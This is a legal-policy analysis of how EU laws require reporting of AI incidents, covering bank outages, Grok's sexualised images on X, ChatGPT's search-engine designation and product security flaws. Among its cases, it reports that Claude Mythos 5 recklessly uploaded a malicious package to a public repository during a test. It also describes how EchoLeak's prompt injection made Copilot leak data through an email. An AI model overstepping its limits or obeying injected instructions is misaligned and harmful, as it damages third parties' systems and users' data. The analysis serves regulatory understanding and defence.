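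Some of the suggestions would also help in an ordinary AI outage. The agencies want firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including APIs and AI components, and to map their dependence on outside services. A bank that had done this would already know which model its fraud tool used when the tool failed, and could name it in the first report. The agencies also suggest that firms update their incident reporting to account for AI-assisted attacks and for failures of several systems at once, though the official form stays the same.

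The statement changes very little for model providers. As Mondaq's analysis points out, it is not addressed to suppliers and creates no legal obligations for them, so model providers still have no reporting duty under DORA. The statement mentions the AI Act's extra rules for systemic-risk models, with transparency, technical documentation and cybersecurity as examples, but not the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It also does not suggest that financial supervisors and the AI Office should exchange reports.

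The commercial effect could be larger. A Mondaq article predicts that banks will question AI suppliers more closely about how their models fail, how they report incidents, and which subcontractors and cloud services they rely on. A large bank might refuse to buy a tool if the vendor could not answer. Banks would learn more about their suppliers, but each would have to negotiate for the information separately.

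### Whether model providers are critical suppliers

DORA does allow the European Supervisory Authorities to oversee a technology supplier directly if the financial sector depends on it heavily enough. They first collect the registers from financial firms and then assess how critical each supplier is, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The four criteria are:

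- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- how far they rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

Reliance through a subcontractor also counts, so a model provider could become a critical supplier even if most banks used its models only inside other companies' tools. The lower ranks of the register are important because if a bank listed only its direct vendors, the register would not show this dependence.

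The agencies designated the first 19 companies on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data centre and network operators, and suppliers of specialised financial technology. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The list still had 19 names in September 2026, according to ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026).

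OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list in early December 2026, according to Portfolio, which cites Reuters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop general-purpose models, but they are on the list because of their cloud businesses. If a bank buys a model as part of a designated company's cloud service, the overseers can examine that company. In the invented example, they could examine the cloud host if it was one of the 19, but not the company whose API failed.

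An AI company may soon join DORA's list of critical suppliers. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of these suppliers, said AI companies were interested in joining the system and would probably meet the criteria. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, so AI companies would not have to wait for the agencies to act. Patricia Dunne, a director at Ireland's central bank, said everyone in the field expected an AI company to join the list sooner or later.

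Recent outages have strengthened the case for closer oversight. In October 2026 a fault at Google Cloud disrupted many European financial institutions for several hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. The ECB plans to review banks' dependence on cloud providers as part of its priorities for 2027 to 2029. The European Supervisory Authorities have begun to include AI risks in their examinations of critical suppliers and intend to expand that work in 2027.

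If a model provider were designated a critical supplier, its lead overseer, one of the three agencies, could demand documents, including incident reports, inspect the company and make recommendations. The provider would not have to file the same incident reports as a bank. The bank would remain responsible for its own services and still have to report its major incidents. The Commission has an observer in the forum where the overseers discuss critical suppliers, so it could learn of a serious failure there. But the observer need not come from the AI Office, and DORA does not require anyone to pass the news on.

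## The DSA and Grok's sexualised images on X

Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, produced huge numbers of sexualised images, many of them of real people. X had no reporting duty comparable to that of a bank under DORA, which must send its supervisor three reports if its payments stop for three hours. The DSA relies instead on user complaints, risk assessments and questions from the European Commission, and none of these is known to have given the first warning about the images.

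### What Grok produced

X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025, users could give Grok a photo of a real person to alter. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in sexualised images from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then told Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

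The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published an estimate of three million on 22 January, according to LexisNexis. Its estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children.

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images. The Center did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images altered a real person's photo without consent. Neither estimate is limited to the EU.

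The figure for children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This number is extrapolated from about 100 images in the same sample (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000). With so few images, chance alone could move the total by about a fifth in either direction, so "at least" is too strong. The Center counted images that appeared to sexualise children, some of which might not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The lowest plausible figure is still in the thousands.

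### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's features before launching them. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm.

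The Commission also extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, takes part in the new investigation because X has its EU base in Ireland.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. The Commission has fined three companies under the DSA so far, including X, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. X's €120 million fine dates from December 2025 and was unrelated to Grok's images. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the reasons as X's paid blue checkmarks, gaps in its advertising records and its restrictions on researchers.

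### How the Commission learned of the images

The Commission does not appear to have said what first alerted it. Grok posted the images publicly, so any X user could see them. French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors and to the media regulator Arcom on 2 January, and a Commission spokesman publicly called the images illegal on 5 January. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors. On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

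The most likely source is therefore the press or the site itself, perhaps with help from national authorities. X provided information later, and officials told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that its compliance officers had been "cooperative". One official doubted that X would have made any of its changes without the Commission's involvement. There is no public evidence that X raised the problem first.

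### What the DSA has in place of incident reports

| DSA provision | Who receives the information | What it could have revealed about Grok | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notices (Article 16) | X | Links to individual illegal images | As soon as somebody complained |
| Suspected crimes (Article 18) | Police or judicial authorities | Images that suggested a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Promptly after X became aware of them |
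| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The Commission and the Irish regulator | That users could undress people in photos, and who might be harmed | Before launch, if X expected a critical effect on its risks |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | The same, through X's reports | Which safeguards Grok had | With the risk assessment |
| Published assessments and audits (Article 42) | The public | An edited version of both | Up to three months after X received its audit report |
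| Researcher access (Article 40) | Independent researchers | How many images there were and how they spread | Quickly for public data, after months for internal data |
| Information requests (Article 67) | The Commission | Anything it thought to ask about | After it suspected a problem |

A notice under Article 16 goes to the platform rather than to an authority. The complainant explains why the content is illegal, says where it is, and normally gives a name and email address, though complaints about child sexual abuse can be anonymous. X could have received thousands of notices in the first days of January without having to tell any authority that the number had risen sharply.

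Some of this information reaches the Commission in another form. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send its reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. The platform can mark the content as "synthetic media", but the database has no field for the name of the AI model. The database also records only the action a platform takes on content, so an image that X left online would not appear in it.

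Grok's own account posted many of the images. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that users provide, so X could argue that Grok's replies are not hosted content and that Article 16 does not cover them. That argument would be risky because X would then lose, for those replies, the protection from liability that hosting services have for their users' posts.

Article 18 is the closest thing in the DSA to an incident-reporting rule. The DSA's recitals give child sexual abuse offences as an example of the crimes Article 18 covers, so X probably had to report some of the images of children to the police. If X could not identify the country concerned, it could inform the Irish authorities, Europol or both. It is less clear that X had to report fake nudes of adults, because these may not threaten the person's "safety". Either kind of report would concern a suspected crime by a user, and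 Article 18 does not require the police to pass it on to the Commission's DSA or AI staff.

The pre-launch risk assessment under Article 34 could have given the Commission the earliest warning, since the Commission would have received it before seeing any of the images. Grok's image tool seems critical enough to need one, because it edits photos of strangers on request and X had 112 million monthly EU users when the Commission designated it in 2023.

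Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. According to RTÉ, officials said that X appears to regard Grok as a separate entity. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concludes instead that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. Grok comes in three variants, and her argument is strongest for the one that answers requests in public posts on X. A separate Grok app would be easier to treat as a different service.

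A timely assessment might still have missed the danger and given Grok a low risk rating. In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because it judged its controls adequate. Across its reports, X also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages. A timely assessment would at least have given the Commission a document to question before launch.

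The same applies to mitigation. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A full description of X's safeguards might have revealed how small the team was. But X's annual assessments are due around August, so without a special assessment, the next one was more than seven months away when the images appeared, and it would have been published even later.

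Researchers were faster, with the Center for Countering Digital Hate publishing its estimate two weeks after X restricted the feature and four days before the Commission opened its case. The DSA gives researchers a right to a platform's public data, but X's December 2025 fine was partly for obstructing that access, so X was especially difficult to study this way. Researchers would have had to apply through the Irish regulator for internal data, such as the prompts that Grok refused.

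In an information request, the Commission can ask for almost anything, including internal documents, and it can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. These requests depend on the Commission already suspecting a problem, but it can send them before there is a scandal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reported that on 2 December 2026 the Commission sent requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos. The Commission asked whether the companies had assessed the apps' risks and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading them.

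### Why the Grok case is untypical

X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, belong to the same group and could see the same public posts, so nobody had to pass a warning up the supply chain. The regulators also belong to one institution, since the Commission enforces the DSA against very large online platforms and houses the AI Office.

xAI also had its own possible duty to report. It has signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, whose fifteen-day limit would apply to harm of this kind. If xAI knew by 5 January what its model was doing, a report to the AI Office would have been due by 20 January, six days before the Commission opened its DSA case. Whether xAI filed one is not public, and the AI Office could not yet have enforced the duty.

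xAI might have had an argument for not reporting. Chatbots often hand image requests to a separate image model. If a smaller model made the pictures, and it did not count as a systemic-risk model, xAI could say that the duty did not apply to it. The AI Office could reply that the chatbot's main model interpreted the request and so was indirectly involved.

### When another company's model made the image

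Suppose someone uses an app built on another company's model to make a fake nude of a colleague, then posts it on a social network. The colleague sends a notice under Article 16. The platform removes the picture, tells the colleague its decision, gives the uploader its reasons and adds an entry to the Commission's database. If it suspects a crime that threatens the colleague's safety, it also informs the police. At the end of the year, the platform may include the picture in a total in its risk assessment.

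None of these steps requires the platform to contact the app's maker or the model provider, and the platform may not know who they are. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, companies that put generative AI systems on the market before August must mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. This requirement already applied to newer systems. The mark should help platforms recognise AI images, but it need not name the model, and people who make abusive images have good reason to remove it.

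A platform that could identify the model would be free to send the model's provider a sample of the images and the dates they appeared. The provider could compare these with its records of prompts, and might then find the accounts responsible and repair the safeguard that failed. But a platform has little commercial reason to do this, since it has met its own duties once it removes the images.

The Commission could close this gap in an individual case. Article 67 lets it question the platform and any other business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. If it were investigating a platform over a wave of images from one outside model, it could send questions to the model provider, which would learn of the harm from the request. The request would probably come weeks or months after the images had spread.

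### The AI Act's presumption and the AI Office's powers

Under Recital 118, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, very large platforms and search engines with built-in AI models are presumed to meet the Act's "corresponding obligations" because they are subject to the DSA's rules on systemic risk. The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

This presumption should not extend to incident reports, because the DSA has no matching duty and a recital cannot create an exemption that is missing from the articles. The presumption makes more sense for risk assessment, but for Grok it would rest on an assessment that X's annual reports do not contain. It is also unclear whom the presumption protects. If a platform used another company's model, that company might claim the presumption even though it had never seen the platform's assessment.

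The AI Office has had a more direct way to investigate since July 2026, when it became the sole supervisor of Grok on X, which runs on a model from the same corporate group and is part of a very large platform. According to Mondaq, the Office can seek information from providers of such systems through a simple request, which they may ignore, or a formal decision. A misleading answer to either can lead to a fine, as can an incomplete answer to a formal decision. The Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people there.

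With these powers, the AI Office could have examined how xAI built and tested Grok in January, while the DSA staff could ask how X assessed its risks. But the Office would still have needed a way to learn when to investigate. The incident reports that providers of high-risk systems will have to send it would not help much, since a general chatbot that edits photos is unlikely to count as high-risk.

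### The ban on nudification tools

The Grok affair also led to a new prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

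A chatbot such as Grok has many other uses, so its safeguards matter most under the EU ban on "nudification" apps. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, they included systems that a company puts on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

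The ban does not require anyone to report a breach, but it may widen an existing reporting duty, because it is plausibly one of the fundamental-rights obligations whose infringement can make an event a serious incident. If a systemic-risk model produced a similar wave of images today, its provider would find it harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

Victims and organisations can complain to national authorities or, for systems that the AI Office supervises, through its complaint tool. A complaint about Grok on X would now go to the AI Office, while complaints about most small nudification apps would go to national authorities. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU remained accessible on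 the first day of the ban.

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or should have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The case for enforcement is strong with X, because Article 34 already required it to assess the risks before a risky launch. The case is weaker for a small app that no very large platform owns, since the DSA's rules on systemic risk do not apply to it.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

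On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought a chatbot directly under the DSA's strictest rules for the first time. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), a category with almost the same duties as very large online platforms. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The threshold for designation is 45 million.

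OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess systemic risks as X does, pay for an annual outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that these duties do not exactly match OpenAI's existing duties under the AI Act.

The designation does not add a duty to report incidents. The duties on user notices and suspected crimes may not apply either, because Articles 16 and 18 cover hosting services and the DSA leaves open whether a search engine is one. The AI Office already supervised ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it, so the designation hardly changes the Office's position. The Commission mainly gains a regular account of ChatGPT's risks.

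It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT that account must cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess it too.

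The Grok investigation raises the same question. If OpenAI launched a new photo-editing tool in ChatGPT in February 2027, it could argue that the tool is unrelated to search and so needs no DSA assessment. A decision that Grok is a related system of X would make that argument much harder to defend.

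## The Cyber Resilience Act and security flaws in AI products

A company that sells software with a security flaw may have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, whereas the DSA did not require X to report the surge in images that Grok produced. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a manufacturer is a company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

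In the hospital example, that company is the maker of the office assistant. Whether the maker has to report an attack through the assistant depends on how the hospital's staff use it.

### Which AI offerings are products

On 27 July 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats software as in scope if the company supplies it to users who run it on their side, and usually as out of scope if it runs remotely and users only access it. The Commission may later publish separate guidance on the overlap with the AI Act.

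| AI offering | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Assistant installed as a desktop program, phone app or browser extension | Yes |
| Chatbot that people can reach only through a browser | Usually not |
| Remote model that an installed product needs, developed by the same company | Yes, as part of the product |
| Remote model that an installed product needs, developed by another company | Not as part of the product, but the manufacturer should treat it like a component |
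| Model file offered for download | Depends mainly on the licence and on how the developer earns money |

The office assistant's maker must report an exploited flaw if the hospital installed the assistant on its computers, but probably doesn't have to if staff open it in a browser, even though the same malicious email could steal the same records either way.

Many chatbots are available both in a browser and as an app. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the Act covers a web application if it supports the functions of a product. The preamble to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), gives the example of a mobile app that needs an API or database developed by the app's manufacturer. If an AI company offers a phone app for its chatbot, the servers that answer the app's requests are therefore part of a product, and a flaw in them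 could be reportable even if most customers use a browser.

Whether a remote model counts as part of a product depends mainly on who developed it. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats remote software as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed it or had it built to order. A licensed service does not qualify, even in a "slightly modified" version. A general-purpose model that a software company rents through an API would therefore not usually be part of the company's product, even with some extra training on the company's own documents.

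One of the draft's examples comes close to this situation. A bank's mobile app includes a customer-support chat that another company wrote and runs. The chat is not part of the bank's product, but the bank should treat it like a component, check its security and limit the damage it could do, for instance by separating it from core banking functions.

A downloadable model file is harder to classify because it consists mostly of numbers, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. Developers usually publish the file with the code that runs it, so a regulator would probably treat the two together as software. Coverage also depends on whether the developer supplies the file commercially. Lewis Silkin notes that the Act covers commercially licensed source code but generally not code shared on public repositories without commercial intent.

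A developer that charges for a model file is its manufacturer, but one that releases the file under a genuine open-source licence and earns nothing from it has not placed a product on the market. Many "open" models have licences that forbid certain uses or exclude very large companies. These models may not qualify as open-source software under the Act, which requires the rights to use, modify and redistribute it freely. The Act's definition also requires openly shared source code, and it is unclear how that applies to a model whose training data and training code are secret. If a model falls outside the definition, its developer can be a manufacturer even if the download is free, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity.

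### What manufacturers must report

The first kind of reportable event is an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this term with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the United States tracks. The American agency CISA publishes its list, whereas a report under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to authorities first.

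The second kind is a severe incident. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has given two examples of events that manufacturers do not automatically have to report, according to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). Publishing a way to exploit a flaw does not mean anyone has exploited it, and a ransomware attack on a customer is not a severe incident if it cannot affect the product's security.

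The theft of a model's weights would probably not qualify either, unless the thieves could use them to get at users' data or functions, because the Act covers the security of products, not the manufacturer's whole computer network. It is less clear whether an outage like the one in the bank example would qualify. The definition mentions the availability of important functions, but the draft guidance treats the failure of an outside service mainly as a risk that the product should be designed to withstand safely.

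The reporting duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026, but they do have to report new exploitation of an old flaw.

### Deadlines and the single reporting platform

As under NIS2, the deadlines start when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. The manufacturer must make this assessment promptly, whether the first sign comes from its own monitoring, a customer or the press.

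Suppose the hospital tells the assistant's maker at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027 that a malicious email made the assistant forward patient records. By 15:00 the maker has reproduced the problem and is reasonably certain that an attacker exploited a flaw in its product. The maker releases a fix on Monday 8 February.

| Report | Latest time | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday 2 February, 15:00 | The product and the EU countries where the maker knows it is available |
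| Vulnerability notification | Thursday 4 February, 15:00 | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken and steps that users can take |
| Final report | Monday 22 February, 14 days after the fix | The flaw, its severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

If the maker reported the event as a severe incident, the final report would be due one month after the second report, or on 4 March if the maker sent the second report at the last moment. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or another measure that reduces the risk becomes available. This could matter for AI products, because a developer may be unable to completely stop a model from following malicious instructions. A new filter or a restriction on what the assistant can do would probably be enough to start the 14 days. Until then, the authorities can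 ask for an interim report.

The manufacturer sends its reports through the single reporting platform, which ENISA opened on 11 September 2026. It files one notification for each event, even if it has subsidiaries in several countries, and chooses the CSIRT of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. If the manufacturer has no establishment in the EU, the right country depends on its authorised representative, importer or distributor or, if it has none of these, on where most of its users are, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

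The first CSIRT to receive a notification passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally sees the notification at the same time as the first CSIRT. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, receive the information they need for their work. In exceptional circumstances, the first CSIRT can delay passing on the notification, and ENISA initially receives only part of it. ENISA does not list the AI Office among the recipients.

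The short early warning does not have to name an AI model either. A page on cyberresilienceact.eu lists the required fields, which include the manufacturer, the product, its version and a summary. The assistant's maker could name the model in the summary, but the early warning would be complete without it.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the event and any steps they should take. If it doesn't do this in time, the CSIRTs can inform users themselves. In the example, the hospital would learn what the manufacturer had found, and other customers might be warned before they were attacked. The model provider would have no right to this notice, because it is a supplier rather than a user of the product.

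Fines for breaking these reporting rules begin only on 11 December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to a second analysis on Mondaq. The smallest companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the two companies made it public in June. An attacker could have used an email to make Copilot leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers did not need to install an update. Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

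If the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules had applied at the time, they would probably have covered Copilot, because people use it inside installed programs such as Word and Outlook, and Microsoft developed the remote service those programs need. But Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak, because nobody had evidence of a malicious attack. According to Sorena's *reporting obligations*, which summarises the Commission's answers to common questions, manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that researchers find in good-faith testing unless there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation.

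EchoLeak would not have been a severe incident either, because the Aim researchers' demonstration that an attack was possible did not compromise customers' data. CSIRTs and ENISA could therefore have remained unaware of a critical flaw in a widely used AI product for about five months, unless somebody told them voluntarily.

This rule has a good reason behind it, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies and criminals, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Its weakness is that the manufacturer usually holds the evidence of exploitation. A customer may have no sign that an assistant has leaked data if nobody clicked on a link or installed anything. If Microsoft had searched its records badly, "no known exploitation" would have been true but not very reassuring. The guidance requires a manufacturer to investigate suspicious events promptly,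 but outsiders can rarely check how thoroughly it does so.

Voluntary reports could fill some of this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report vulnerabilities, cyber threats, incidents and near misses, but the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. Until it does, ENISA advises people who are not manufacturers to contact a national CSIRT directly.

### Whether a misled model is a vulnerability

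EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, a class of attacks in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they cannot always distinguish between the two. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and a tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email easily counts as a susceptibility.

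The case for calling it a product flaw is strongest when the attacker gains something the product should protect. The hospital's assistant could read patient records, accept text from strangers and send messages outside the hospital. Its maker chose to combine these abilities and could have required staff to approve each outgoing message. The model's mistake led to a data leak only because the product gave it these abilities without that check. Microsoft also treated EchoLeak as a product vulnerability and listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

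Sometimes the flaw is better attributed to the model itself. For example, the same short text might mislead one model in 50 unrelated products, but not other models in the same products. Each product maker could add a filter, but the model provider would be best placed to correct the problem. A flaw can also be in both the model and the product. The model provider might then make the model harder to mislead, while the product maker limits what a misled model can do.

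In other cases there is no vulnerability in the Act's sense. If a user persuades a chatbot to write an insulting poem that its developer tried to forbid, no one's data or systems become less secure. Most wrong answers do not affect security either, including the missing allergy warning in the hospital example, which endangered the patient but gave nobody unauthorised access. But if a user can persuade the chatbot to reveal another customer's documents, the flaw clearly affects security.

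A manufacturer might object that this reading would make almost every AI assistant illegal to sell if it counted models' general susceptibility to malicious text, because from 11 December 2027 products must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The objection is serious for that general weakness, but weaker for specific attacks that work under real conditions. The requirement also depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a company could argue that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It could not rely only on the cost of a fix or on a warning to customers.

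### The malicious package that Claude uploaded

The second case began in a 2026 cybersecurity test, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a website from which developers download ready-made code. The model's instructions described the test as a simulation, but it had internet access by mistake, as in Anthropic's other test incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

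If the reporting rules had applied during the test, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the upload under the Cyber Resilience Act. Anthropic is a manufacturer of products such as the Claude app, but the package did not make the app less secure for its users. The package was also software, but Anthropic did not supply it commercially. The same reasoning applies to the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, because a working AI product had harmed somebody else's systems.

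The repository's operator would probably not have had to report either. According to the Act's preamble, merely hosting software on an open repository does not put it on the market. The operator would have to report only for its own products, for example if the incident had compromised a download program it sold.

By contrast, a software company that built the package into its product would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of the incident, and then tell its affected users. Malicious code in a product is one of the two grounds for calling an incident severe, and an incident qualifies if it could lead to such code running in users' systems. If the company had only installed the package on an office computer with no connection to its products, the Cyber Resilience Act would not have applied, although NIS2 might have.

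The company might also be unsure whether an AI model that believes it is in a simulation can be a "malicious actor", but it would not need to decide this for a severe incident. Malice is part of the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, but a severe incident can have an innocent cause, and the manufacturer only has to state in the early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore handles this point better than the NIS2 threshold that depends on suspected malice.

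Even a perfect report from the company would probably not have named Claude. The company could identify the package and the account that uploaded it, but only Anthropic and its testing partner could connect that account to the test. Anthropic briefed the Commission about its test incidents in July, but the Cyber Resilience Act would not have required it to do so.

### The duty to tell whoever made a component

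Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It must also share any fix it has developed. The Act is the only one of the four laws with an express duty to send information up the supply chain. This duty could require the maker of an AI assistant to warn the model provider about a vulnerability in the model.

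The duty is broader than Article 14 in that it applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. If researchers found a defect like EchoLeak and traced it to the underlying model, the product's manufacturer would have to tell the model provider but would have nothing to report to a CSIRT.

Under the draft guidance, manufacturers must tell a component's maker about flaws in the component itself, but not about flaws that arise from combining it with other code. If integration reveals unexpected behaviour in a component, the draft encourages manufacturers to tell its maker but does not require them to. Many prompt-injection flaws arise partly from the way a model is combined with other code. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in its own service, which suggests that Copilot's design was at least part of the problem.

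According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds an exception where the manufacturer can confirm that the component's maker already knows about the vulnerability. Even if every model provider knows about prompt injection, that should not be enough for the exception to cover a newly discovered attack, because a provider can know about the general weakness without knowing which text defeats its latest model.

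Model providers may also receive few fixes under the duty to share them. A product company can rarely repair a model it does not control, so it is more likely to add a filter or remove one of the assistant's permissions. The draft does not require manufacturers to share these changes, because they are made to other parts of the product.

Article 13(6) also does not require manufacturers to report what happened to victims. The assistant's maker would have to describe the flaw to the model provider, but could leave out that an attacker had stolen records from a hospital. If it mentioned the theft anyway, the model provider might learn enough for its five-day reporting period under the Code of Practice to begin.

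### Whether a model reached by API is a component

If the assistant's maker downloads a model and builds it into the product, the model is clearly a component. Much the same is true if the maker runs the model on rented servers, because the maker's own remote software is part of the product and the model is a component of that software. But most businesses that use the leading closed models reach them through an API and never hold a copy.

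There are also good arguments for calling an API model a component. The draft guidance would have manufacturers treat third-party online services "like a component" if the product needs them, and SCHUTZWERK says the final version takes the same approach to third-party storage. The preamble to the Act links the duty to check components with the duty to report their flaws, saying that a manufacturer that discovers a flaw during such a check should inform the component's maker. From a security point of view, it makes little sense to require a warning about a flaw in a small open-source library but not about one in the model that makes most of an assistant's decisions.

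The wording of the Act, however, suggests that the duty in Article 13(6) does not cover online services. The preamble excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility from the Act's scope. The Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw of a product with digital elements, and a model available only through an API may not be a product. The draft guidance applies a duty "similar" to Article 13(5), which concerns security checks on components, but its explanation of Article 13(6) does not extend the duty in that article to online services. Guidance is not binding, so it could not create such a duty if the Act does not contain one.

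| How the product uses the model | Would Article 13(6) require a report to the model's developer? |
|---|---|
| Downloaded model inside the installed product | Yes, for a flaw in the model itself |
| Downloaded model on servers run by or for the manufacturer | Probably, for a flaw in the model itself |
| Modified copy that no longer relies on the original developer for updates | Probably not |
| Another company's model through an API | Uncertain |
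| The manufacturer's own model | No outside developer to tell |

The third row could cover many AI products. The draft exempts manufacturers that have made their own copy of an open-source component and no longer depend on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and never uses later updates to the original might fit this exemption, although other users of the original model could still have the same flaw.

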